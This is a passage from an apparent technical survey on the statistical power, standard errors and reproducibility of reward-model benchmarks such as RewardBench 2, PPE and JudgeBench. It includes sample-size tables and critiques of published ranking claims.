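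When planning an evaluation, the evaluator needs to know its power, the chance that it will detect a true gap of a given size. The usual target is 80 percent. Let δ now be the true gap. The observed gap will vary around δ, and it has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. About 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

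δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(d − δ²)/n]

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²)/δ²

The first factor is 7.84. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons each model would need if the two were tested on separate sets and both were about 75 percent accurate.

| True gap | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 | Separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,170 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,900 | 7,350 |
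| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 29,400 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, while halving the discordance rate only halves it. Miller assumes a variance of 1/9 for the difference on each question, equivalent to a discordance rate of about 0.11, and calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions, but that is far too few to separate two leading reward models a point apart.

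The discordance rate can't be smaller than the accuracy gap. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives an upper limit of p_A + p_B − 2p_A p_B, which is the rate two models with unrelated errors would produce. For two models at 75 percent accuracy the limit is 0.375, and at that rate pairing wouldn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. Real pairs of models are usually well below the limit. Wang found that for language models the variance of the paired difference is typically close to p(1 − p), which implies a d of about 0.19 at 75 percent accuracy and 0.09 at 90 percent. Even Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's retrained copies of one small reward model disagreed on 15 to 19 percent of pairs, so the 0.20 column is the safer guess for models around 75 percent.

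For pairwise accuracy, an evaluator can measure d by running both models on unlabelled pairs, then calculate how many comparisons to collect. This works because when two reward models prefer different responses, exactly one of them agrees with the label. The method fails for best-of-N accuracy, because two models can choose different responses and both be wrong.

Someone who only has to pick a model may not need significance. The higher scorer is the better model 95 percent of the time if the true gap is 1.64 standard errors, so 2.7 replaces 7.84 in the formula. With d at 0.10 and a two-point gap, about 670 comparisons are enough to pick a model, while someone who wants to publish a claim that one is better needs 1,950.

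Small evaluations also exaggerate the gaps they find. With 500 comparisons, a d of 0.10 and a true gap of two points, power is only 29 percent. An observed gap has to reach 2.8 points to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the better model overstates its lead. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that this was a realistic worry in earlier language research. On MRPC, a test with 1,725 items, it estimated that a new model had to improve on the best existing one by 1.6 points to give 80 percent power, but the average improvement in the papers surveyed was 0.6 points.

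Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, compared ways of choosing video frames for a question-answering model on 900 questions, then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the results. In 35.8 percent of the subsets, the effect had the opposite sign from the full set. On all 900 questions, Lin's own selection method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.7 to +4.1. That interval rules out a five-point gain but not a three-point one, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two methods are equally good.

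The formula needs an extra term for AI judges, whose verdicts can change between reruns, but not for reward models that output a number. Averaging several runs shrinks that term but does not reduce the variation between prompts. One of Miller's examples uses 198 questions and invented variances. Going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap detectable with 80 percent power from 13.2 points to 7.5, and further runs would lower it only a little more.

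### What this means for Eρ²

The discordance rate d is roughly twice the relative error variance of a single comparison, the variance behind Eρ². In the earlier decision study, that error variance was 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.10. The difference between two models contains one such error from each model, so its variance is about 0.20. This variance also equals d − δ², which is close to d when the gap δ is small. The invented components therefore correspond to the 0.20 column of the table.

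The smallest gap detectable with 80 percent power is therefore about four times the relative standard error (2.8 × √2). The design with 1,000 prompts and one pair each had a relative standard error of one point, so it can reliably detect gaps of about four points or more. Its Eρ² was 0.90 for models whose true accuracies had a standard deviation of three points. If those accuracies are normally distributed, only about a third of model pairs are at least four points apart. So although 0.90 is high for the overall order, most pairwise comparisons on such a benchmark would be underpowered.

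### Several pairs from one prompt

The sample sizes in the table assume independent comparisons. If a benchmark has k pairs per prompt, the variance of the average is larger than the formula implies by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between results on two pairs from the same prompt. When comparing two reward models, those results are the A-minus-B differences. If ρ is 0, pairs from the same prompt are as informative as independent pairs, and if ρ is 1, every pair after the first adds no information. The invented components give a ρ of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, so four pairs per prompt have a design effect of 1.6. Detecting a two-point gap with a d of 0.20 then takes about 6,300 comparisons on 1,570 prompts, compared with 3,900 comparisons on 3,900 prompts when each prompt has one pair.

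MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller reports that the standard error of a single model's accuracy on it was 1.62 points when accounting for the grouping and 0.86 when ignoring it. The ratio is 1.88, and its square, 3.5, is the design effect. That implies a ρ of about 0.28 and makes the 2,500 questions equivalent to about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. The effect may well be smaller when comparing two models, since a problem that is hard for both in every language cancels out of the difference.

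*What Proves You Wrong* (2026) is structured more like a reward model benchmark. Its test of research ideas uses 200 sets of background literature, each with four proposals and therefore six pairs. Accounting for this grouping widened the confidence intervals by 11 to 27 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.05 to 0.12. The language models still ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples, because the gaps between them were large.

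The simplest way to handle all this is a prompt-level bootstrap. From a benchmark with 500 prompts, the evaluator draws 500 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all the pairs for each drawn prompt. The evaluator calculates the gap between A and B on this sample, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the gaps as the confidence interval. The evaluator must score both models on the same draws to keep the benefit of pairing. Resampling individual pairs instead of prompts would treat the pairs as independent and make the interval too narrow.

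Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, because a formula can give the clustered standard errors. Bootstrapping is more useful when a benchmark combines best-of-N accuracy with category weights, because the evaluator can apply the benchmark's scoring rule to each resample. Comparing training methods rather than finished models also requires resampling training runs, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did with five runs per method. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) handles routine cases, including paired and clustered comparisons.

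### Testing a whole leaderboard

Ten reward models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5 percent level would still produce about two significant differences on average. With 100 models and 4,950 pairs, it would produce almost 250.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5 percent. For 45 tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 3.26. Putting 3.26 into the sample-size formula slightly more than doubles the number of comparisons, so a two-point gap with a d of 0.20 takes about 8,400 instead of 3,900. For 4,950 tests, it takes about 13,800. The number of comparisons needed therefore grows much more slowly than the number of tests. An evaluator who only wants to know which models can be distinguished from one reference model chosen in advance has 99 tests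 instead of 4,950 and can use a lower threshold.

A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared differences that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no bigger than 5 percent times its rank divided by the number of tests. It declares that difference and all those ranked before it significant. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this procedure to check whether reward models lose confidence in the better response under ten kinds of disturbance, including changes to prompt formatting. This standard is probably more sensible for a leaderboard, where a few wrong verdicts among hundreds do little harm, while Bonferroni suits a claim that one particular model beats all the others.

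### Labelling only where models disagree

The sample sizes so far count all comparisons, but only those on which the two models disagree need labels. If both models prefer the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference between them is zero. The evaluator can run both models on a random sample of unlabelled pairs and pay for labels only where they disagree. With a d of 0.10, detecting a two-point gap takes 1,950 pairs but only about 195 labels. Dividing the imbalance by all 1,950 pairs still gives an unbiased estimate of the gap, although each model's own accuracy remains unknown. The labels need to be good because two models probably disagree most often on pairs that people also find hard to judge.

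Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, go further and label only the largest disagreements. Their method (PMDC) works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a large pool and collect five responses to each from randomly chosen language models.
2. Score every response with all ten reward models, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
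3. For each pair of reward models, calculate how much their preferences differ on every pair of responses to the same prompt. If A scores the two responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, A's margin is +0.7, B's is −0.3 and the discrepancy is 1.0.
4. Keep the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancies for each pair of reward models, 450 in all.
5. Ask a judge, in this case Claude Sonnet 4, which response is better. A reward model wins if it agrees with the judge and its opponent doesn't.
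6. Turn the wins into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reward model a strength and treats the difference between two strengths as the log-odds that one beats the other.

Labelling every pair of responses would have taken 10,000 verdicts, and PMDC used 95.5 percent fewer. The ranking stayed nearly the same in five runs with different prompts and language models, and five response pairs per pair of reward models gave almost the same order as 100. Rankings based on ten randomly chosen response pairs varied much more, but that baseline is weak. If two models disagree on 20 percent of pairs, ten random pairs contain about two disagreements. A comparison with ten random disagreements would have been a fairer test of whether choosing the largest ones helps.

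Results on the chosen comparisons no longer estimate ordinary accuracy. When two models disagree, one is right and the other wrong, so the rates at which models agree with the judge on such a set have to average about 50 percent, however good the models are. The ten published rates run from 24.9 to 91.6 percent and average 49.9. Each rate measures how a model did against the other nine. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9 percent, but it wouldn't necessarily do worse than a coin flip on ordinary pairs.

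PMDC can even rank two models in a different order than accuracy would. Suppose A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 random pairs and B is right on 60 of them. B is then two points more accurate. But if A is right on eight of the ten largest disagreements, PMDC ranks A first. An evaluator may want this ranking if large scoring errors do more harm than small ones, but it doesn't show which model is more accurate overall. The rescaling in step 2 could also affect the result, because one extreme score compresses the rest of that model's scores into a narrow range and changes which disagreements count as large.

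Luo and colleagues take Skywork's fall as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate it. Land and Bikel similarly suspect that the model is too closely fitted to public benchmarks. But selecting extreme cases could also explain some of the drop, and the judge's preferences might matter too. In one published case, two responses both correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide. The judge preferred the more comprehensive one, while a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. However, the majority vote of three human researchers matched the judge on 94.5 percent of 200 selected pairs, so the judge's preferences were not unusual.

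The saving also depends on having few reward models. With 100 models, choosing ten response pairs for each of the 4,950 model pairs would mean 49,500 selections from a pool of only 10,000 response pairs. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing every pair of models separately. It uses agreement and disagreement across the whole group to decide what to label next, and updates the probability that each model is the best. On 26 tasks with ordinary classifiers, it cut the labelling needed to find the best model by more than 70 percent compared with the previous best method. However, it is designed to find the best model, and ranking all of them is harder.

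Selective labelling can still give a valid estimate of accuracy if examples are chosen at random with known probabilities. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer) derives the probabilities that give a comparison between two models the most power for a fixed labelling budget. Each labelled example is then weighted by the inverse of its selection probability, so an example chosen with probability 0.1 counts as ten. *Active Testing* (2021) uses similar weights to remove the bias that comes from using the model under test to help choose test examples. PMDC always takes the pairs with the largest discrepancies, so every other pair has no chance of selection, and no weighting can recover the accuracy on those pairs.

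## What the published benchmarks are large enough to show

Most papers that introduce a reward model benchmark report scores without standard errors. The published sizes, scoring rules and leading scores are enough to calculate rough standard errors, which range from about 0.4 points to more than two.

RewardBench, now mainly of historical interest, has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs that differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact. The overall score averages four sections with equal weight (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning).

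RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, five of which use best-of-four accuracy. Malik and colleagues determined the correct response differently in each domain. For factuality, two AI judges had to agree. For precise instruction following, where a prompt might forbid the letter u, a program checked the constraint. For mathematics, the researchers took a majority vote among answers and then verified every item by hand. The sixth domain, Ties, has 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model earns credit there for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the right ones. *BiArbiter* (2026), which presents a small judge model, counts 8,977 candidate responses in the whole benchmark, which leaves about 19 for each Ties question after allowing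 four for every other prompt.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers from two language models. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the accuracy calculation leaves out ties. The other part takes its prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following, and includes 32 responses to each of 2,555 prompts. Answer keys and unit tests supply the labels. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of responses were right, since those are of little use for evaluating a reward model. Pairwise accuracy uses only five pairs per prompt. The researchers sampled prompts from the same tests separately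 for each of the four language models that wrote the responses, so some problems probably appear more than once.

*Diffusion Reward Models* lists JudgeBench, a test of whether a judge can spot the correct answer, as two sets, of 350 and 270 pairs. Two other sets measure something closer to taste. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four responses in different styles for each of 1,097 instances. For each response, they had AI models write a prompt that makes it the best choice, in three wordings, so each instance has 12 prompts. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, used 2,830 questions, each from a different user. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that follows the user's personal criteria and one that violates them.

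| Benchmark | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Label source | Scoring rule | Typical leading score | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 2 | Known errors, checked by hand | Pairwise, mean of four sections | 95 | At least 0.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 4 (about 19 in Ties) | Varies by domain | Best-of-four, mean of six domains | 84 | 1.1 |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 | 2 | One user's vote | Pairwise, ties left out | 71 | 0.4 |
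| PPE, correctness | 2,555 | 32 | Answer checks | Five pairs per prompt, mean of five tests | 75 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| JudgeBench, larger set | 350 | 2 | Correct answer | Pairwise | 82 | 2.1 |
| JudgeBench, smaller set | 270 | 2 | Correct answer | Pairwise | 82 | 2.3 |
| RMGAP | 13,164 in 1,097 groups | 4 | Which response the prompt was written for | Best-of-four, mean of four domains | 49 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
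| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 | 2 | Which response follows the user's criteria | Pairwise, in three domains | 75 | 0.8 |

The lower figure in each range in the table assumes that all comparisons are independent, while the upper figure counts all comparisons from the same prompt or group as one observation. The upper figure is probably too high for RMGAP. A reward model that always scores the same one of the four responses highest gets exactly a quarter of the group's prompts right, so its correct and incorrect choices within a group partly offset each other.

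If Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences holds, the gap between two reward models has about the same error as a single score. The smallest gap a benchmark can detect with 80 percent power is then 2.8 times the figure in the last column, or about one point for PPE's human votes, three for RewardBench 2 and nearly six for the larger JudgeBench set.

### RewardBench 2, domain by domain

The overall score on RewardBench 2 is an unweighted mean, so a domain with 102 prompts counts as much as one with 495. Its standard error is

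SE = (1/6) × √[Σ p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the accuracy in a domain, n is the number of prompts there, and the sum runs over the six domains. The scores below are those of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 84.1.

| Domain | Prompts | Score | Standard error of the domain score | Share of the total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 33% |
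| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 3.1 | 23% |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 1% |
| Ties | 102 | 81.2 | 3.9 | 35% |

The sum is 0.00422. Its square root is 0.065, and dividing by six gives 0.0108, or 1.1 points. Treating 84.1 percent as the accuracy on 1,865 pooled prompts would give 0.85 points. The benchmark is therefore about as precise as a pooled test of 1,140 prompts. (The Ties figure is an upper bound, because partial credit makes scores vary less than all-or-nothing scoring with the same average. Even with no error at all from Ties, the total would be 0.87.)

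The instruction following, mathematics and Ties domains together contain 24 percent of the prompts but account for 91 percent of the error variance. Doubling the number of prompts in those three domains would require 445 new prompts and cut the standard error to 0.8, while doubling the other three would require 1,420 and leave it at almost 1.1.

Using only part of the benchmark can make scores less precise. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain to develop its method. That leaves 1,263 test prompts, of which only 60 test instruction following. At Skywork's accuracies, the mean of the five domains would have a standard error of 1.6 points. *Beyond Rubrics* averages three runs, but this doesn't make up for having fewer prompts.

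Changing the scoring of Ties also makes totals hard to compare. *VERA* (2026) has its judges pick one best response in Ties, whereas the published scores include margins. According to the paper, this means that neither the Ties scores nor the averages are comparable. Differences within a single domain can still be clear if they are large enough. In VERA's tests, adapting an 8-billion-parameter judge to new preference data lowered its Safety accuracy from 81 to 50 percent. With 450 prompts, the standard error of each accuracy is about two points.

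### Gaps at the top

*Skill-RM* (2026) presents a system that gives a judge model written evaluation procedures and checking tools. In the paper's main comparison on RewardBench 2, the five best systems score 85.0, 84.1, 82.9, 82.3 and 82.0. An observed gap has to exceed about 2.1 points to be significant, but adjacent systems here differ by at most 1.2. Among the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, the median gap between adjacent models is under half a point, and the largest is 2.0.

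Skywork's two-point lead over the runner-up on that older list, LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, depends almost entirely on one small domain. Skywork got 106 of the 160 instruction-following prompts right and LMUnit got 87. That 19-prompt difference accounts for two points of the total score, and Skywork's advantages and disadvantages in the other five domains roughly cancel. *BiArbiter* reports that its model beats Claude Opus 4 in the same domain by 44.4 percent to 41.9, a difference of four prompts, 71 against 67.

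RewardBench 2 can detect larger effects. Skill-RM raised the score of its underlying judge, Qwen3.5-27B, from 81.1 to 85.0, a gain of about 3.6 standard errors. The evidence that the method helps on this benchmark is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the resulting system is better than Skywork's model.

The paper also averages scores on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and Skill-RM leads Skywork on this average by 86.2 to 85.6. JudgeBench adds a disproportionate share of the error to the average, as the small domains do within RewardBench 2. If the paper used the set of 350 pairs, the average has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and roughly 70 percent of the error variance comes from JudgeBench. On JudgeBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge gained 1.3 points, or about five pairs out of 350. A larger Qwen judge gained 18 points, which is more than any reasonable error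 estimate could explain.

Some published claims rest on score gaps too small for any current benchmark to resolve. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) reports first place on the RMB benchmark, with 0.743 against 0.738 for GPT-4o. RMB averages four accuracies, pairwise and best-of-N for both helpfulness and harmlessness. A gap of half a percentage point at that level would need about 29,000 independent comparisons to be significant, nearly twice the largest set in the table. On RMGAP, the two best models score 49.27 and 49.16 on best-of-four accuracy, and their order reverses on pairwise accuracy.

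### What one best-of-four prompt is worth

Suppose a reward model prefers the correct response to a wrong one 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If a prompt has three equally difficult wrong responses, the simplest extension of the Bradley–Terry model puts the odds of choosing the correct one at 9 to 3, or 75 percent. As in the logistic model earlier, one result provides P(1 − P) of information about the reward model's ability, where P is the probability that it chooses correctly.

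| Pairwise accuracy | Expected best-of-four accuracy | Information in one pair | Information in one best-of-four prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 86% | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.5 |

One best-of-four prompt gives as much information as two to three pairs for strong models, but slightly less than one pair for models below about 63 percent pairwise accuracy. Scoring the same four responses as three pairs would give slightly more information, because best-of-four scoring doesn't distinguish one ranking error from three. At 90 percent pairwise accuracy, the three pairs would give about 2.5 times the information of a single pair.

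Real results fit this model only roughly. RMGAP's best scalar reward model scored 70.0 percent on pairs and 49.2 percent on best-of-four, where the predicted score was 43.7. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge model that scored 59.3 percent on RewardBench 2 in pairs and 35.1 percent in best-of-four, where the predicted score was 32.7. A likely reason is that errors cluster in prompts where several of the three wrong responses are hard to reject, so a model gets fewer prompts wrong than it would if its errors were spread evenly.

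### Saturation

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.0 on the original RewardBench. A model with that score gets about 150 of the 2,985 comparisons wrong. Together, those 2,985 comparisons provide about as much information as 760 would at 75 percent accuracy.

The problem is hard to see from the error bars, because they shrink as scores rise. RewardBench's pooled standard error halves from 0.8 points at 75 percent accuracy to 0.4 at 95 percent. But the earlier example's gap of 0.16 in log-odds shrinks faster in percentage points, so it falls from nearly four standard errors to two.

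Small flaws also matter more when models miss so few comparisons. Thirty comparisons are 1 percent of RewardBench, so 30 memorised prompts are enough to raise a score by a point. After releasing its first reward models, Skywork removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with the benchmark's prompts.

Models can still improve on RewardBench 2 as a whole, and Stanford AIMS Lab does not list it as saturated, but two of its domains, Focus and Safety, are close. They make up half of its prompts, and Skywork's leading model missed about 23 of those 945. Perfect scores in both domains would add only 0.8 points to the model's total. Precise instruction following has the most room for improvement, with scores from 35 to 66 percent among the 21 leading models, but it has only 160 prompts.

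### Do intervals of ±0.03 confirm a ranking?

Ma and colleagues do report uncertainty, using 95 percent Wilson intervals, a standard interval for proportions, for six scalar reward models in each of the benchmark's three domains. The intervals extend about 0.03 either way, and the paper concludes that the rankings are "statistically robust rather than artifacts of random variation".

Averaging the three domains gives these scores:

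| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Gap to the next model |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.0 | 2.4 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.6 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 67.1 | 0.1 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 67.0 | 0.9 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66.1 | 11.7 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.5 | – |

The average has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the gap between two models has the same standard error, it must exceed 1.7 points to be significant. InternLM2-1.8B is clearly last, and InternLM2-7B is probably first, although its lead would fall just short of significance if the top two models made unrelated errors. The other four can't be put in order, because only the highest and lowest of them are far enough apart to distinguish. Within a single domain the required gap is about three points, so the 0.6-point gap between the top two models in Arts and Entertainment is too small to be significant.

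The intervals apply to new questions from the same source, with responses written and labelled in the same way. They don't cover changes in how the evaluation is run, and the paper contains an example of how large the effects of such changes can be. To check that reward models weren't relying on stylistic cues, the researchers had another language model paraphrase every response and compared accuracy before and after. On the original responses in that comparison, Skywork-V2-8B has an accuracy of 62.0 percent, 6.6 points below its average in the table above, and drops from second place to fourth. InternLM2-20B is 6.4 points below its average in the table, and InternLM2-1.8B is 5.0 points above. Whatever their cause, these differences are about twice the reported margin.

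The paraphrase check also uses the intervals in a way that favours its conclusion. Ma and colleagues consider accuracy statistically flat because it changed by at most 2.1 points, which is within ±3 points. But each reward model judged the same pairs before and after paraphrasing, so the relevant standard error is that of the paired difference. On 2,830 pairs, a shift of 2.1 points is statistically significant if paraphrasing reversed fewer than about 32 percent of the model's verdicts. The change is small in practical terms, but the intervals don't show that it is due to chance.

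Because Gemini-3-Flash wrote every response, we can't tell from the data whether another writer would have produced a different order. Each prompt also appears in only one wording. On RMGAP, the scalar model with the highest accuracy kept the same ranking of all four responses across three paraphrased prompts only 58 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues calculate the correlation between the rankings and downstream performance from six reward models, and adding more pairs per model would not increase that number.

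### Which results are open to checking

Personalized RewardBench publishes a confidence interval for each reward model's accuracy, which is unusual among these benchmarks. The main results tables for RewardBench 2, RMGAP and PPE's correctness part contain none. Frick and colleagues do include confidence intervals in some of PPE's other metrics, which measure how well a reward model's preferences separate the 20 language models that wrote the responses.

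Later users of a benchmark sometimes add the missing intervals. *CLM-as-a-Judge* gives bootstrap intervals for every judge on every benchmark it uses. Its judge scored 54.9 percent on RewardBench, with an interval from 52.7 to 57.0, which is low but better than guessing. The paper also gives an interval for a change in accuracy, which is more useful for comparing models. Retraining the judge's output layers raised its accuracy on the pairwise version of RewardBench 2 by 5.4 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 7.7.

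Item-level results are more useful than any published interval because anyone can use them to count the disagreements between two models and calculate the paired error directly. Stanford AIMS Lab has released them for 188 models on 1,824 items from the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. About 2 percent of the entries are fractions, which arise when a reward model gives several responses the same top score. A second release from the lab, *JudgeBench*, covers 19 judges on 350 pairs, each shown in both orders.

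The RewardBench 2 release has enough models and prompts to estimate the real spread between reward models and the relative error of a single prompt, two of the quantities for which the earlier decision study used invented values. It has only one set of responses and one label per prompt, so the effects of prompts, responses and labels can't be separated.

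## What studies of repeated measurement found

The RewardBench 2 release records one result for each reward model on each prompt. To find out how much of that result depends on the conditions, researchers have to change a condition and measure again. They have done this for reward models by varying the scoring software, the training run and the wording of the text, mostly in separate studies. Studies that vary several conditions together exist only for other kinds of AI evaluation.

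### Scoring the same text again

A reward model that outputs a number has no randomness of its own, but the software around it can still change its score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, whose scores barely moved when they changed numerical precision, also tried to reproduce published benchmark results. In twelve comparisons on RewardBench or RewardBench 2, covering seven reward models, their scores differed from the published ones by at most 1.0 point, with a median of 0.35. The median gap between adjacent models in the top 21 on RewardBench 2 is also under half a point, so two adjacent models could swap ranks just because different labs tested them. ArmoRM showed a larger difference, scoring 4.8 points below its published result on RewardBench 2.

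Wrong settings can distort scores more. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects post by a RewardBench developer, describes a user who ran a reward model called Beaver on pairs from another dataset, UltraFeedback, and changed only the batch size, which is the number of texts the software scores at once. Agreement with the labels was 42.9 percent at a batch size of one, 47.6 at two and 48.0 at three. The user also had the wrong chat template, the text that marks where the user's message ends and the response begins. With the right template and two fixes to how the software pads and truncates text, agreement ranged only from 45.2 to 46.1 percent across batch sizes from 1 to 20.

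Beaver's score changed easily because the model barely distinguished better responses from worse ones. On average it scored the better ones 0.16 lower, while scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 3.5. But a much stronger model's accuracy also rose from 76.4 to 77.6 percent when the batch size went from 1 to 20, a net change of 11 pairs out of 985. Interconnects describes an error of 1 to 3 percent as unavoidable on most results. The newer reproductions suggest that a carefully checked set-up can usually achieve a smaller error.

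Adding prompts won't remove an error that affects the same sort of response every time. For example, many reward models take their score from a marker at the end of the text, and truncating a long response can cut that marker off. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the marker, four of the five models they tested became much worse at recognising which prompt a response belonged to. Reproducing a published score before testing anything new is a sensible precaution, as is running all the models being compared through the same set-up.

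### Training the same model again

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained models partly because they had lost the weights of some of them after scoring. Retraining from the logged settings did not reproduce the originals, and the retrained copies ordered 15 to 19 percent of pairs differently.

Suppose two such copies are equally accurate and disagree on 17 percent of pairs. On 1,000 independent comparisons, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.17/1,000), or 1.3 points, so it will exceed 2.6 points about one time in 20. A two-point win for one training method over another, with one run of each, is therefore weak evidence, and it is weaker still because some runs really do turn out better than others. The disagreement rate doesn't show how large those real differences are, since two copies that disagree on 17 percent of pairs could be equally accurate or several points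 apart.

Disagreement between models is also a poor sign of whether a change in method had an effect. In one experiment, the researchers trained some models with each prompt's average rating and others with averages shuffled between prompts. The two kinds of model ordered 16 percent of pairs differently, no more than retrained copies of a single model did. Yet accuracy was 68.1 percent with the correct averages and 66.4 percent with the shuffled ones, and the correct averages led to better response selection in all five matched pairs of runs.

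Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resampled both prompts and training runs, which a claim about training methods requires. Their main result, the advantage of 0.118 rating points at the larger model size, had an interval from 0.072 to 0.160. The interval may be somewhat too narrow because each method had only five runs. Both model sizes were small, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger reward models may vary more or less between runs.

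### Rewording the text

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B looks much more stable in one study than in another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored responses under three rewordings of each prompt and found that the wording accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in the model's scores. But on RMGAP, the benchmark by Zhou and Li, the same model kept its ranking across three paraphrases only 58 percent of the time.

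These results are compatible. Differences between prompts account for about 53 percent of the variance in the model's scores, but they don't help order responses to the same prompt. Wording accounts for about 6 percent of the remaining variance, compared with 3 percent of the total. If scores follow a bell curve and rewording shifts each response's score independently, rewording would reverse about 11 percent of pairs. On RMGAP, 42 percent of rankings changed. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and changes if any of them reverses, so at least 7 percent of pairs must have reversed.

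Much of this instability averages out in a benchmark with, for example, 1,000 prompts, because an unlucky phrase in one prompt is unrelated to an unlucky phrase in another. This instability counts as interaction between models and prompts when the variance is split into components.

Generative judges are less stable. Zhou and Li asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to rank the four responses in a single reply. Its pairwise accuracy was 69.8 percent, close to the Skywork model's 70.0 percent. But it gave the same ranking under all three wordings only 16 percent of the time, and a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, did so less than 2 percent of the time. Having the large judge score each response separately raised consistency to 40 percent but lowered pairwise accuracy to 58 percent. Some of the inconsistency may come from the judges' own randomness rather than the wording.

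Wording shared by all prompts is a more serious problem because adding prompts doesn't average out its effect. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. In every RewardBench mathematics pair, the correct response put its final answer in a box and the wrong one put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from above 95 percent to 73 percent. Testing ten times as many pairs in the original format would have shrunk the error bar but left the score just as inflated.

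The researchers also trained two reward models, one by the standard method and one with an extra penalty for scoring paraphrases differently. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench and on the altered versions.

| Section | Standard, original | Penalised, original | Standard, altered | Penalised, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
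| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The standard model wins every section on the original text and loses three of the four on the altered text. Some alterations are stress tests that few users would produce, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program. Paraphrasing alone lowered the standard model's scores by 5 to 12 points, depending on the section. Even this drop may overstate the effect, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have blurred the difference between some responses. But random rewording of typical text should help about as often as it hurts, so a drop in all four sections suggests that the model was fitted to the benchmark's style.

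### Asking an AI judge again

A generative judge can give different verdicts on identical text. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check a response against a list of criteria and answer yes or no to each. During training, a language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge assessed every response several times on each criterion. Let φ be the share of the variance in single verdicts that comes from real differences between responses.

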